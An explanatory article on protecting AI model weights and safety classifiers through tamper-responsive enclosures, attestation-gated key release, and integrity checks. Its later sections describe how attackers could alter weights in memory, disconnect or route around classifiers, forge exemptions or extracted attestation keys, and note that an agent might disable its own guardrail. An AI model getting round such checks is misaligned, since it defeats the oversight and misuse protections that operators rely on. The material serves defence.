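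Legal and safety problems would remain even if the method worked every time. The tests required federal, state and local permits and licensed staff. According to BSides Las Vegas, an organisation using the method might need permits to store and handle explosives, safety procedures for installation and maintenance, and staff training. It would also need approval to ship the finished units and a plan for disposing of them. The engineer proposed to develop containment that would let people transport and use the units without a licence, but he had not yet built or certified it.

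Containment would have to protect people even when deliberate tampering triggers the response as intended. It would also have to protect a technician who set off the sensors by mistake, or who was replacing a neighbouring part when a sensor failed. A false trigger in an explosive device could injure somebody, whereas one in a bank's security module wastes time and money. Erasing a key already makes encrypted weights unreadable, so explosives offer little to a company concerned only with theft of its model.

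### Getting the heat out

Nvidia's B200 accelerator can produce 1,200 watts of heat, all of which has to cross the boundary of the enclosure. That is nearly 170 times the 7.2 watts typical of the IBM 4758.

The boundary could run between the chip and its cooler, in which case it must conduct heat extremely well. Petrie and colleagues estimate how a solid copper wall would perform, using the formula for heat flowing straight through a slab:

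ΔT = PL / (kA)

Here ΔT is the temperature difference between the two sides of the wall, P is the power, L is the wall's thickness, A is its area, and k is the thermal conductivity of its material, which for copper is 401 watts per metre per degree. For a 700-watt chip of 820 square millimetres and a wall 2 centimetres thick, the difference is about 42°C. If the outer surface is at 20°C, the chip will reach 62°C, which is a safe temperature for a GPU. With 1,200 watts passing through the same area, the difference would be 73°C, although a larger chip would reduce it by spreading the heat over more area.

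But plain copper can't detect tampering. A sensing layer also needs insulation between its tracks, and ordinary plastic conducts heat about 2,000 times less well than copper. By the same formula, a plastic film a tenth of a millimetre thick between the 700-watt chip and its cooler would add more than 400°C. Designers therefore can't simply wrap a GPU in flexible sheets like IBM's. They would need an electrical insulator that conducts heat well, or they would have to put the sensing layer elsewhere.

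The alternative is to enclose the cooler along with the chip. Air cooling then requires openings in the wall. The flexHEG designers suggest filling them with metal-coated foam, which would let air through but leave no straight path for a tool. A radio sensor could record the foam's particular shape and detect changes to it.

Newer systems often need liquid cooling, because air can't carry away enough heat when accelerators are packed closely together. Nvidia's NVL72, a rack holding 72 accelerators, pipes liquid directly to the chips. The pipes could pass through the enclosure wall with a porous barrier inside them. Alternatively, liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and transfer its heat through the wall to a second liquid outside. A closed loop avoids giving an attacker a channel to the chip, but its pump and seals would presumably be inside the enclosure, which nobody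 is supposed to open.

Heat also affects the sensors. GPUs run hotter than the processors in security modules, and Petrie and colleagues list sensor calibration among the changes designers would have to make. They think the cooling problem is probably solvable, but that each design needs its own thermal calculations.

### A chip, a tray or a rack

An enclosure could surround one chip, a circuit board, a tray of several accelerators or a whole rack. Larger enclosures are easier to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular accelerator, and a manufacturer could build them to the standard dimensions of data-centre equipment. The main argument against larger enclosures is that accelerators break down.

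*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* favours enclosures that nobody can open once they are closed, because an attacker could pass off tampering as maintenance. Such enclosures would prevent technicians from dealing with faulty hardware in the usual way, by opening the machine and replacing a part. These faults can be frequent. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems.

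If each enclosure holds one accelerator, staff can swap a faulty unit as they do now. With more accelerators, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the failure rate of each and n is the number inside. If 5 per cent of accelerators fail each year, a sealed tray of four has about a 19 per cent chance of containing a failed one after a year, and a sealed rack of 72 has about a 97 per cent chance. The rack would lose three or four accelerators a year on average.

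One solution is to include spare accelerators, just as solid-state drives include spare memory, so that the enclosure keeps working after a few failures. How well this works depends on the network. In an NVL72, the accelerators connect through central switches, which can direct traffic to a spare fairly easily. Google arranges its TPU accelerators in a grid where each passes data to its neighbours, so one failure disrupts the routes around it.

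Breaking into a larger enclosure also gives an attacker access to more accelerators. Larger enclosures have more surface where an attacker could find a flaw, and a false trigger affects more hardware.

A larger enclosure, however, has less data to encrypt, because data needs encryption only where it crosses the boundary, and more of the fastest connections, which are the shortest, fit inside. The designers estimate that encrypting and authenticating one byte takes about 75 operations, and that an Nvidia H100 accelerator can perform 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations a second. The share of the accelerator's capacity that encryption would use is therefore 75 times the data rate in bytes per second, divided by 1.98 × 10^15.

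| Connection | Data rate | Share of an H100's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Processor to its own memory | 3,000 GB per second | 11% |
| NVLink, between nearby accelerators | 900 GB per second | 3% |
| PCIe, towards the wider network | 128 GB per second | 0.5% |

In practice, dedicated circuits would probably do this work, but the proportions would be similar. A boundary around the processor alone leaves the memory connection exposed. Enclosing the memory too leaves only the slower links exposed, and enclosing an entire NVL72 could also keep the NVLink traffic inside, because the switches are in the same rack.

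These considerations favour different enclosure sizes for different purposes. A company that wants to protect its weights soon, in a building it controls, might accept a sealed rack with spares. The 2024 proposal, which had to withstand attacks by the chips' owners, put each accelerator in its own enclosure. The designers also suggest combining a protective layer on the chip with a larger enclosure. The layer would force an attacker to use specialised equipment such as a focused ion beam, and the enclosure would make it harder to bring that equipment near the chip.

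### Attacks by states

The flexHEG designers became less confident that enclosures could stop the strongest attackers. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues called it unclear whether states could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* had concluded that states probably could. This is a judgement about what well-funded laboratories can do, since neither report describes a successful physical attack on a current device. The tools for such attacks are improving. O'Gara and colleagues note that electron microscopes and focused ion beams are getting cheaper, and the semiconductor industry can't keep them entirely out of attackers' hands because it needs them to find faults in its own chips.

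The designers could not estimate the cost of breaking into each additional device, which matters more for limiting computing than for protecting weights. If opening each enclosure cost $1 million, a state that wanted to steal a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars would pay, because it would need to open only one. A state that wanted to free 10,000 accelerators from their restrictions would have to spend $10 billion, and might do better to build or smuggle other chips. An enclosure that fails to protect weights from a state could therefore still enforce a limit on computing.

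That argument assumes the cost stays high. A state might employ thousands of specialists to develop a method and then apply it as a production process, and a flaw in the guarantee processor's software could let the state skip the physical work. O'Gara and colleagues think accelerators become obsolete quickly enough to provide some protection. If chips last about three years and each new generation fixes the known weaknesses, attackers have to keep starting again. Variation between designs would also limit how many chips a single method could open.

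A state might also help design or manufacture the enclosures it later wants to defeat. The 2025 report gives the example of an enclosure deliberately made vulnerable to one type of laser. Sabotage could also take the form of a hidden trigger that disables a rival's accelerators. This threat is worse if the tamper response permanently destroys chips, so Petrie and colleagues require that nobody be able to set off the response maliciously on a large scale.

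### What exists now

The best independent evidence comes from products that were not designed for AI accelerators. Laboratories tested IBM's modules for certification at level 4 of FIPS 140-2, and a complete server has also been certified under that standard. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes the ENFORCER SRX1 as the first cloud-ready server with level 4 certification, although this is promotional material and all FIPS 140-2 certificates have since moved to the historical list. A sealed server is closer in scale to what AI developers need than a 7-watt card, but certification doesn't show that an enclosure could withstand attacks by a state or cope with the heat of modern accelerators.

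TamperSec, a young company, is developing enclosures specifically for AI hardware, with sensor layers and conductive tracks to detect tampering. The company claims that its product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to a chip, but this is not an outside laboratory's finding.

In 2024 flexHEG's designers were assembling a demonstration prototype from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, mostly for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements, but wanted the full technology ready for large-scale use by 2027. In an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, advocates of flexHEG called for a three-year research programme costing about $30 million. The programme would produce a mature prototype with an enclosure that erased secrets and disabled the chip, and industry could then develop this into a product. The essay argues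 that companies are unlikely to do this early work unaided, because much of the benefit would go to the public. A three-year programme that began at the end of 2026 would finish at least two years after the designers' target.

The 2025 engineering report proposes building a tamper-evident enclosure first. It budgets 2 to 10 person-years for that step, within a project costing $10 million to $100 million. It gives tamper resistance a lower priority, partly because companies will probably develop it themselves to protect their model weights.

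In November 2026, AMD announced three Versal TR chips, which have some of these features and combine processors with circuits that customers can reconfigure. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* explains that manufacturers mount most high-performance chips face down, which leaves the back of the silicon exposed. Near-infrared light passes through silicon, so attackers who remove the lid and grind the chip thinner can watch its transistors switch or disrupt them with a laser. The metal shields on the front don't detect this.

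AMD bonds a second chip full of sensors across the entire back of the main chip. If someone tampers with this layer or removes it, the main chip won't start. AMD also refers to a "cryptographic binding" between the two chips, which probably prevents an attacker from substituting a different sensor chip. The Versal TR also has a detector for voltage glitches, including those that affect two power supplies at once.

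This is close to the chip-sized enclosure that the flexHEG designers discuss, and AMD expects to sell it as a standard part. However, its intended customers are in defence, finance, data-centre networking and industrial infrastructure, and the chips are much smaller than the accelerators that train frontier models. Backside shields date back to at least 2017, when the French research institute CEA-Leti presented one. Researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute wrote in 2024 that such defences work very well but are expensive and need a lot of customisation. AMD may have reduced that cost, since customers can develop a product on the ordinary version of the chip and switch to the protected one later without redesigning the product.

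AMD cautions that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof" and that the protection covers only specified physical attacks. TechRadar found no public link to the documents that specify those attacks. Outside researchers cannot check how well the sensor layer works until AMD supplies samples, which it plans to do in the second half of 2027.

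## Weights that decrypt only on approved hardware

A developer can keep the decryption key off a machine until the machine passes a check, whereas a sealed enclosure has to detect an intruder and act before the intruder reaches the key. The developer encrypts the model weights before sending them out, and a key server releases the key only to genuine hardware running approved software. If someone has altered the software, the server withholds the key and the weights stay unreadable. The machine doesn't have to erase anything, so a mistaken refusal usually causes a delay rather than data loss.

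Weights that decrypt only on approved hardware let a developer run a model in a building that somebody else controls. Some customers insist on this, including governments that want AI systems on computers inside their own borders. A contract can forbid the customer from copying the weights, but the developer has no technical way to enforce it once readable weights have left its data centre.

### Confidential computing

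Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data, is still too slow for large models, so the machine has to decrypt the weights to run them. Confidential computing confines the decrypted copy to a hardware-isolated part of the computer called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that the operating system never holds. It also switches off debugging tools, which an operator could otherwise use to pause the program and inspect its memory.

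*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, is a reference design for running models this way. It assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the rest of the server, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. The attacker could be a hacker or an employee of the cloud company.

The weights also have to reach the accelerator, which is a separate device from the main processor. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's confidential mode extends the protected boundary to include the GPU and encrypts both the link between the processor and the GPU and the NVLink connections in systems with several GPUs. The processor's TEE can take exclusive control of an accelerator that lacks such features, but the weights then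 cross the link unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement isn't completely secure.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that encrypting the link slows a Llama model with 8 billion weights by less than 7 per cent and one with 70 billion by close to zero. The larger model probably does more calculation for each byte that crosses the link, so encryption takes a smaller share of the time.

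### How the key is released

The key server needs to know what software the machine is running. In a measured boot, each stage of the startup process computes a fingerprint of the next stage before running it. A security chip combines the fingerprints in a register, using a hash function H:

new value = H(old value ‖ fingerprint of the next component)

The symbol ‖ means the chip joins the two values end to end. The final value, which engineers call a measurement, depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. If someone substitutes a modified component, the measurement changes, and nothing loaded afterwards can feasibly restore the expected value.

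The hardware signs the measurement with an attestation key, and a chain of certificates links that key to the manufacturer.

1. The program in the TEE contacts the key server, which replies with a challenge, a random number that it will accept only once.
2. The program generates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key stays inside the TEE.
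3. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurement and tied to the challenge and the temporary public key. If the developer's policy requires a particular kind of GPU, the GPU supplies signed evidence too.
4. The server checks that the certificates lead back to the manufacturer and that nobody has revoked them. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just issued and that the measurement is on the approved list.
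5. If every check succeeds, the server encrypts the weight key with the temporary public key and sends it. The program decrypts the key, then the weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the core of this exchange. The single-use challenge and the revocation check come from the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard released by the company OPAQUE.

Without the challenge, an operator could save a statement from an unaltered machine, modify the software and then send the saved statement. The temporary key prevents an operator from obtaining the weight key by forwarding a statement from an approved machine elsewhere. The server would encrypt the weight key for the approved machine, and the operator's machine couldn't read it.

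The measurement covers only what the machine loaded at launch, so it does not change if an attacker later exploits a programming error in the approved software.

Approval also doesn't make the software safe. A program with a function for exporting weights can pass every check and still have that function. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the source code open to inspection by both the model's owner and the company hosting it. Each side also needs to know that the running program came from that code. One way to confirm this is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file, so both sides can compile it and compare results. Without such a check, an attacker who compromised the computer that builds the program could insert a way to leak the weights, and both sides would approve the measurement of the altered version.

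### Where to keep the key

The simplest place to keep the key is the cloud company's own key-management service, which may already support attestation. However, the key is protected there by an access policy that an administrator can edit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage and edits the policy so that he can decrypt them. The cloud company could also bypass the policy, although the design is supposed to make trusting the company unnecessary.

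The model's owner could instead run the key server on its own machine. The owner then has to secure the connection, protect the keys, and write software that checks attestation statements, which is hard to get right. If the software doesn't validate signatures properly, an attacker can substitute a malicious program and still obtain the key.

A third option is to generate the key inside the TEE and never let it leave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights effectively requires this for models that need protection from state-backed thieves. This design is awkward to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage of their own, so the key server may have to run continuously and keep its keys only in encrypted working memory.

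For especially risky models, the owner can also keep the key server offline and connect it only when a machine needs to decrypt the weights, which gives an attacker fewer chances to request a key. If each copy of the model is encrypted with a different key, a leaked key can decrypt only one copy.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) in September 2026. The release consists of a developer-preview specification, a Python software kit and a public test suite. The manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the conditions for decrypting them, including which software measurements are acceptable. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key server, both sign it.

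Most confidential computing products protect a customer's data from whoever runs the service. In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, told Help Net Security that "WCM protects the model from the customer." Even a customer who owns the server and has administrator access shouldn't be able to read the weights.

The key server must be set up in advance to accept only a specific manifest. Otherwise a customer could write a manifest that approved a modified program, sign it with their own keys and send it with their request. The signatures would be valid even though the builder had never agreed to the conditions.

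Siddique demonstrated the refusal in Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* by running the public example twice with the same manifest. The first request contained the approved measurement, and the software released the key. The second contained a different measurement, representing a modified program, and the software refused because that measurement was not on the accepted list. Both requests used made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key, and the example loaded no model weights. It therefore shows that the decision rule works, but doesn't test whether hardware would keep a real key secret.

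The test suite has the same limitation. Its 91 cases are split into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. They cover signatures on manifests, decisions about releasing keys, control of a running model, and records of models derived from other models. OPAQUE's own software passes all 91, as expected of tests published with the code. The tests should be more useful to other companies for checking whether their own versions of WCM make the same decisions.

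Passing the tests doesn't certify a product, because the tests use synthetic certificates instead of the manufacturers' real ones and omit cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. A company could pass every case and still deploy WCM on a machine that leaked its weights, so it would need a separate test on the hardware it planned to use.

OPAQUE says it has run the key exchange on an Nvidia H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. This is better evidence that the protocol works with real attestation hardware, but it is the company's own account, and a successful exchange doesn't show that the design would withstand an attack. OPAQUE also says that two independent builds of its software kit matched across 5,948 files. Matching builds help outsiders confirm that the published software came from the published source code, as in the reproducible builds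 that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend.

### Revoking access

A developer may want to withdraw access when a contract ends or someone finds a flaw in the approved software. Removing the software's measurement from the approved list makes the server refuse the next request. This step is easy to forget when a company retires an old version. An attacker could then reinstall the flawed version, pass attestation because its measurement is still approved, and exploit the flaw once the key arrives.

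Revoking a machine's access by refusing its future key requests doesn't remove the key or decrypted weights already in its memory. Other systems that check credentials locally have the same problem. Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* reports that system-wide revocation of the digital tokens that prove a user's identity isn't always possible when services can validate a token without consulting a central server.

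WCM deals with this by making authorisation temporary. The running program must renew it at set intervals and, if a renewal fails, stop serving the model and wipe its key. With a 24-hour interval, a revoked machine could continue for up to a day, or 12 hours on average if the revocation came at a random moment. With a one-hour interval, it would stop within an hour, but every honest customer's machine would also stop if the key server went down for longer than that.

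The program also needs to get the time from a source the customer can't alter, because a customer who controls the server might set its clock back to prolong an expired authorisation. Siddique leaves deployment teams to supply this source and to connect the renewal check to the software that serves the model. He also cautions that a Python program's record of wiping a key doesn't prove that the memory is clear. The program would also have to erase the decrypted weights from the GPU, because it could keep using them without the key.

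WCM is a kill switch as well as a tamper response. Each machine's authorisation is temporary, so a builder can shut down even an unaltered machine by declining renewal.

Access is harder to revoke on small devices that work offline. In *Tessera*, the design for edge devices, the developer packages the model key with a fingerprint of one approved application, then encrypts the package with one device's public key. That device's secure processor releases the model key only to the approved application. Another device can't decrypt a copy of the package, but the package doesn't expire, so the original device could keep decrypting the weights unless the designers added a separate expiry check.

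Revocation also can't recall stolen copies of the encrypted weights. A thief can keep them in case the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption. Re-encrypting the model under a new key protects later copies, but the thief's file still opens with the old key.

### When a signature can be forged

All of this depends on the attestation key remaining secret. Physical attacks published since 2025, including *TEE.fail* by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, have extracted attestation keys from mainstream processors, even on fully updated machines, so a valid signature no longer proves that a machine is intact.

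Someone with a stolen attestation key could sign a false statement that an approved program was running in a TEE. The key server would find a genuine certificate and the right measurement, and release the weight key. Help Net Security points out that WCM can't tell authorised use of an attestation key from use by an attacker who has extracted it. OPAQUE acknowledges the research and doesn't claim to have solved the problem. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key's certificate, but only after someone discovers the theft.

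Intel and AMD reply that physical attacks are outside the threat model for these products. They designed server TEEs for data centres, where the operator is responsible for keeping intruders away from the machines. This division of labour is reasonable when a developer trusts the cloud company's physical security and is worried about hackers or other customers on the same server. It fits WCM's main purpose poorly, because a customer who runs a confidential model in its own server room has unlimited physical access to the machines and is also the party that isn't supposed to see the weights.

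Buyers may not realise that the protection stops there. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a claim by the digital-asset company Vaultody that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". The published attacks contradict this. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, RAND's 2024 report requires the TEEs that guard the most dangerous models to include protection against physical attacks. Processors whose makers exclude such attacks can't meet that requirement on their own.

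Chuang and colleagues report that some operators have responded by checking where the hardware is. A key server can require proof that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or accept only individually listed processors known to be in one. An attacker could then no longer buy a processor, extract its key at home and use that key to obtain secrets. But neither check helps a developer whose customer insists on keeping the machine.

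A tamper-responsive enclosure would address this case by detecting the attempt to reach the hardware. It could erase the decrypted weights and the attestation key, or disable the processor if the key is permanently built into it. The machine could then no longer sign statements, and the key server would refuse it. The server would also have to reject processors without an enclosure, because otherwise an attacker could extract a key from an unprotected processor of the same model. Attestation would complement the enclosure by detecting altered software that the enclosure's sensors would miss.

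### How honest users get locked out

A firmware update can lock out a machine that nobody has attacked. Even a small change to the firmware produces a completely different measurement, and the new value doesn't show whether the change was a security fix or a malicious modification, so the key server has to compare it with a list of trusted reference values. IETF's *CoRIM* (2026), a draft internet standard for distributing such lists, explains that a verifier needs these values from manufacturers, distributors or device owners in addition to fresh evidence from the machine. If a customer installs an update before the new value reaches the server, the next key request fails.

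One remedy is to approve the new measurement before anyone installs the update and keep the old one on the list for a while. But if the update fixes a security flaw, keeping the old measurement lets attackers continue using the vulnerable version, while removing it immediately locks out every customer who hasn't updated. With WCM, the builder and custodian both sign the conditions, so a new measurement presumably needs both signatures, which could add to the delay.

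An expired certificate causes the same refusal even if the machine hasn't changed. If many machines depend on one certificate, they may all fail on the same day. The key server can also refuse a replacement processor if it accepts only listed processors and nobody has added the new one.

The key server may also be unreachable because of a network fault or an outage, or because its owner chooses to keep it offline. A machine that already has the key can keep running until its next renewal. A machine that restarts has to request the key again, so a brief power cut during a long outage could stop machines that would otherwise have kept running. Letting machines start without the check when the server is unreachable would avoid this, but an attacker could then bypass the check by disconnecting the network.

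These failures are usually much easier to repair than the accidental erasure of an IBM security module. The key is still on the server, and the machine can resume work once someone updates the list, renews the certificate or restores the connection. The main harm is downtime, which could be serious for a hospital or bank that relied on the model.

The exception is a key that exists only in a TEE's working memory. A power failure would erase it just as a tamper response would, leaving the encrypted weights unreadable. The owner could encrypt the model again from another copy, if there was one. For the most sensitive models, though, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the unencrypted original once the encrypted version is ready. An owner who did that without a protected backup of the key could lose the model in a power failure.

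## Deployed safeguards that stop the service when altered

In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium showed that an attacker could change an AI model's answers by compromising a component of the data centre running it. According to a CNN story carried by Scripps News, the researchers tampered with the weights remotely and greatly raised the probability that a model assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another scenario, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user had no sign of it.

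Eclypsium ran the demonstration on an Nvidia platform. Nvidia replied that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Its researchers had already studied part of the problem in *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, which reports 18 vulnerabilities in the small computers that administrators use to manage servers remotely. But servers can still be vulnerable in practice because, according to Eclypsium, the memory access protections depend on how operators configure them. The attack works only if the attacker has network access to particular server components and certain security settings are switched off.

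Two independent hardware experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible. But Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject, since its *Technical Blueprint* (2026) advertises a product that compares server firmware with about 15 million known good versions. The demonstration also doesn't show how many data centres are vulnerable.

An attacker with this kind of access could target a model's safeguards instead of its answers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the classifiers that screen Claude Opus 4 as separate language models. They monitor inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information, initially only about biological weapons. If the attacker disconnected such a classifier, the model would work as well as before, and ordinary users would probably not notice.

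### Signed files, a measured start-up and a rule

To protect against these changes, the developer first signs a fingerprint of the weights and another of the classifier. A server checks the files against these fingerprints when it loads the model. This detects any changes made after signing but not earlier ones, so the developer also has to protect the process that produces the files. Anthropic requires signed code changes and extra reviewers for sensitive parts of its software, and its build pipeline verifies signatures.

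An attacker who controls the server could remove the code that compares the fingerprints. A measured start-up, like the one that key servers rely on, lets a remote party detect the removal. Finally, a rule in the serving program prevents the model from answering unless the classifier is present and unchanged. The start-up measurement has to cover the code containing this rule, because otherwise the attacker could edit the rule without changing the classifier.

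The classifier must also be on the only route between the model and the user. Otherwise, an attacker can leave it running, unaltered, and send traffic around it.

### Making removal cost the attacker the model

Suppose a key server releases the key to the encrypted weights after checking only the program that runs the model. An attacker could delete the classifier and still receive the key. The developer can prevent this by combining everything into one measurement:

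M = H(encrypted weights ‖ classifier ‖ settings ‖ serving program)

As before, H is the hash function and ‖ joins the values. The machine can fingerprint the weights while they are still encrypted, so it can compute M without the key. If an attacker removes or alters the classifier, M changes and the server does not release the key, so the attacker has only the encrypted weights.

The measurement should include the settings because changing them can stop an unchanged classifier from blocking anything, for example by raising the score at which it intervenes. *KNOX* (2026), a design for running generative models under enforced rules, applies the same idea to a policy. A protected program signs the policy together with the user's prompt and the applicable regulations, so nobody can later substitute a more permissive version.

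Anthropic exempts some users from its classifiers' restrictions because legitimate science sometimes overlaps with dangerous uses. A strict "no classifier, no model" rule would lock these users out. To allow exemptions, the developer would have to sign each one and have the serving program check it. Anyone who could forge an exemption could then get around the classifier without removing it.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built and tested part of this arrangement to address developers who advertise a safeguard and then skip it. They put an open-source guardrail (a program that screens an AI agent's inputs, outputs and actions) into a wrapper program and ran the wrapper in a trusted execution environment on Amazon's cloud. The hardware signed a statement covering the wrapper and each response, and users could check that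 statement themselves.

The researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, and the measurement did not match in any of them. They also changed a byte of the signed statement in 100 trials and the response in another 100, and verification caught every change. Any sound hash function should produce these results, so the trials confirm that the software worked as designed but don't measure its resistance to a skilled attacker.

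The protected environment made the guardrail and the agent's responses 25 to 38 per cent slower. Signing each statement took another tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a typical one that could run the agent unprotected, although both cost less than 20 cents an hour. An operator that already rents large machines for its own model would see a much smaller increase.

In this experiment, a developer who removed the guardrail lost the proof but kept access to the model. The underlying model, GPT-5.1, ran elsewhere and answered requests over the internet, so there was no key to withhold. For removal to cut off access to the model as well, the guardrail and the encrypted weights would have to share a measurement.

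Jin and colleagues also warn against treating a valid statement as proof of safety. One guardrail they used, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe examples in their test. A developer can study an open-source guardrail to find inputs that get past it. The agent loads after the measurement, so if it can run commands inside the protected environment, it might disable the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only text prompts at that stage.

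### Changes after start-up

A start-up check examines the files only when they load. The model may then run for weeks, and Eclypsium's attack changed the weights in memory during that time. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes research that altered more than a thousand bits in the memory of one Nvidia graphics card and about 200 in another. According to Eclypsium, small changes made in an earlier attack of this type cut a model's accuracy from 80 per cent to under 1 per cent.

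The operator can repeat the check while the model runs. Fingerprinting everything each time is expensive, so one option is to divide the weights into blocks and check a random sample. Suppose a model has a million blocks, an attacker has altered one, and the server checks 1,000 random blocks every minute. The chance of finding the altered block in any one minute is

1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001

An alteration would go undetected for an average of 1 / 0.001 = 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. Half would be detected within 11.5 hours, but one in twenty would last more than two days. An attacker who altered a block and restored it within a minute would face at most one check, with a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping it.

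Sampling works much better against large changes. If fine-tuning or a swapped file altered every block, the first check would detect the change. With 1,000 altered blocks, it would do so about 63 per cent of the time.

Random sampling prevents an attacker from predicting when a block will be checked, provided the choice of blocks stays secret. Checking the blocks in a fixed order would find a single lasting change within 17 hours, and in about 8 hours on average, but an attacker who knew the order could alter a block just after its check and restore it before the next one.

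A full check reads 1,000 times as much data as the sample. For a one-terabyte model, each block is a megabyte and each sample a gigabyte. Assuming a checking processor can fingerprint two gigabytes a second, the sample takes half a second and the full check takes 500 seconds, just over eight minutes. Nine such processors working in parallel could complete a full check every minute, which would catch a lasting change within about a minute.

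The accelerators could do the checking themselves, since an H100 can read its own memory at 3,000 gigabytes a second. But this takes time away from answering users, and a pause of 1.2 seconds each minute would use 2 per cent of the machine's capacity. In Axios' *Generative AI puts GPU security in the spotlight* (2024), Ofir Israel of the security firm Check Point said that even a 2 per cent loss of GPU function costs the cloud company or its customer a lot. An attacker who controlled an accelerator could also make it report a false result, which is a reason to use separate hardware for the checks.

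A sensible compromise is to check every weight in the safeguard and a sample of the other weights. Llama Guard 3, for example, has 8 billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the same processor could check all of them in eight seconds.

Fingerprints of the weights can't detect a fault in the chip that processes them. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* describes an image classifier that behaved normally in tests of the software alone but gave the answer the attacker chose when it ran on a doctored chip. One of the researchers recommends monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs, as well as inspecting the chips.

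### What to do when a check fails

A fingerprint mismatch can occur without an attack. A faulty memory cell can change a weight, and an operator can update a classifier without updating the list of approved fingerprints. Updates may be frequent, because Anthropic aims to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks of discovering a new way around them.

The safest response for users is usually to fail closed, which means stopping the service when a check fails or can't finish. A developer that runs the model on hundreds of servers can do this without a full outage by withdrawing the affected server and sending its traffic to the others. But if all the servers share a classifier, one failure there would stop the whole service.

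Failing closed also gives attackers a way to cause an outage. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* reports a flaw that let outsiders crash a monitoring service on GPU servers without logging in. Researchers found more than 2,000 servers with the service open to the internet, and Nvidia has since released a fix. The service monitors hardware, not weights, but an integrity checker could have a similar bug. Crashing the checker would stop a model that fails closed, while a model that fails open would keep running without that protection.

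Reloading a clean copy repairs accidental memory errors and undoes changes made only in memory. But reloading can take several minutes for a large model, may erase evidence that investigators need, and doesn't remove an attacker who still controls part of the server. An operator could reload after the first mismatch and isolate the machine after a second.

If the classifier is down but nobody has tampered with the server, the service can fall back to a weaker model that is safe to offer without that classifier. Users get poorer answers, but some service continues. After an intrusion, the weaker model would have to run on a different machine, since the attacker could also alter a model on the compromised server.

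An alert lets the service keep running while somebody investigates, but that person may ignore it. Anthropic's coding agent originally asked for permission before every potentially risky action, and according to The Decoder this disrupted work so much that many developers turned off all the safety checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier that replaces these requests, partly because users don't want to be interrupted. An integrity alarm should be much rarer, but operators might start to ignore one that memory errors set off every week. For a safeguard against severe misuse, it makes more sense to stop the affected server immediately and alert someone at the same time.

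### What developers have published

Developers have published little about what happens when a safety classifier is unavailable, and the clearest published rule is to fail open. According to Microsoft's documentation for its Azure AI service, if the content filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering. The response includes an error message saying so, but its status code is 200, the usual code for success. A customer's application that checks only the status code would pass the unfiltered answer on to the user.

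This seems to happen in practice. In *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users described receiving answers with the filter's error flag, in one case for four days. Their posts don't show whether the filter had stopped or the flag was wrong.

In the automatic mode of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a classifier reviews each action before it runs, looking for things like mass deletion of files. If the classifier can't evaluate an action, the program blocks it "for safety", according to an error message listed in Anthropic's documentation. The Decoder reports that control returns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that the classifier sometimes blocks harmless actions.

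That rule doesn't cover the classifiers that screen Claude's answers for biological weapons information. The description of these classifiers in Anthropic's 2025 report covers how the company trains and tests them, but not whether Claude keeps answering when one is down. Anthropic may have a good reason to keep this private, because an attacker who knew that Claude kept answering would have a motive to overload the classifier.

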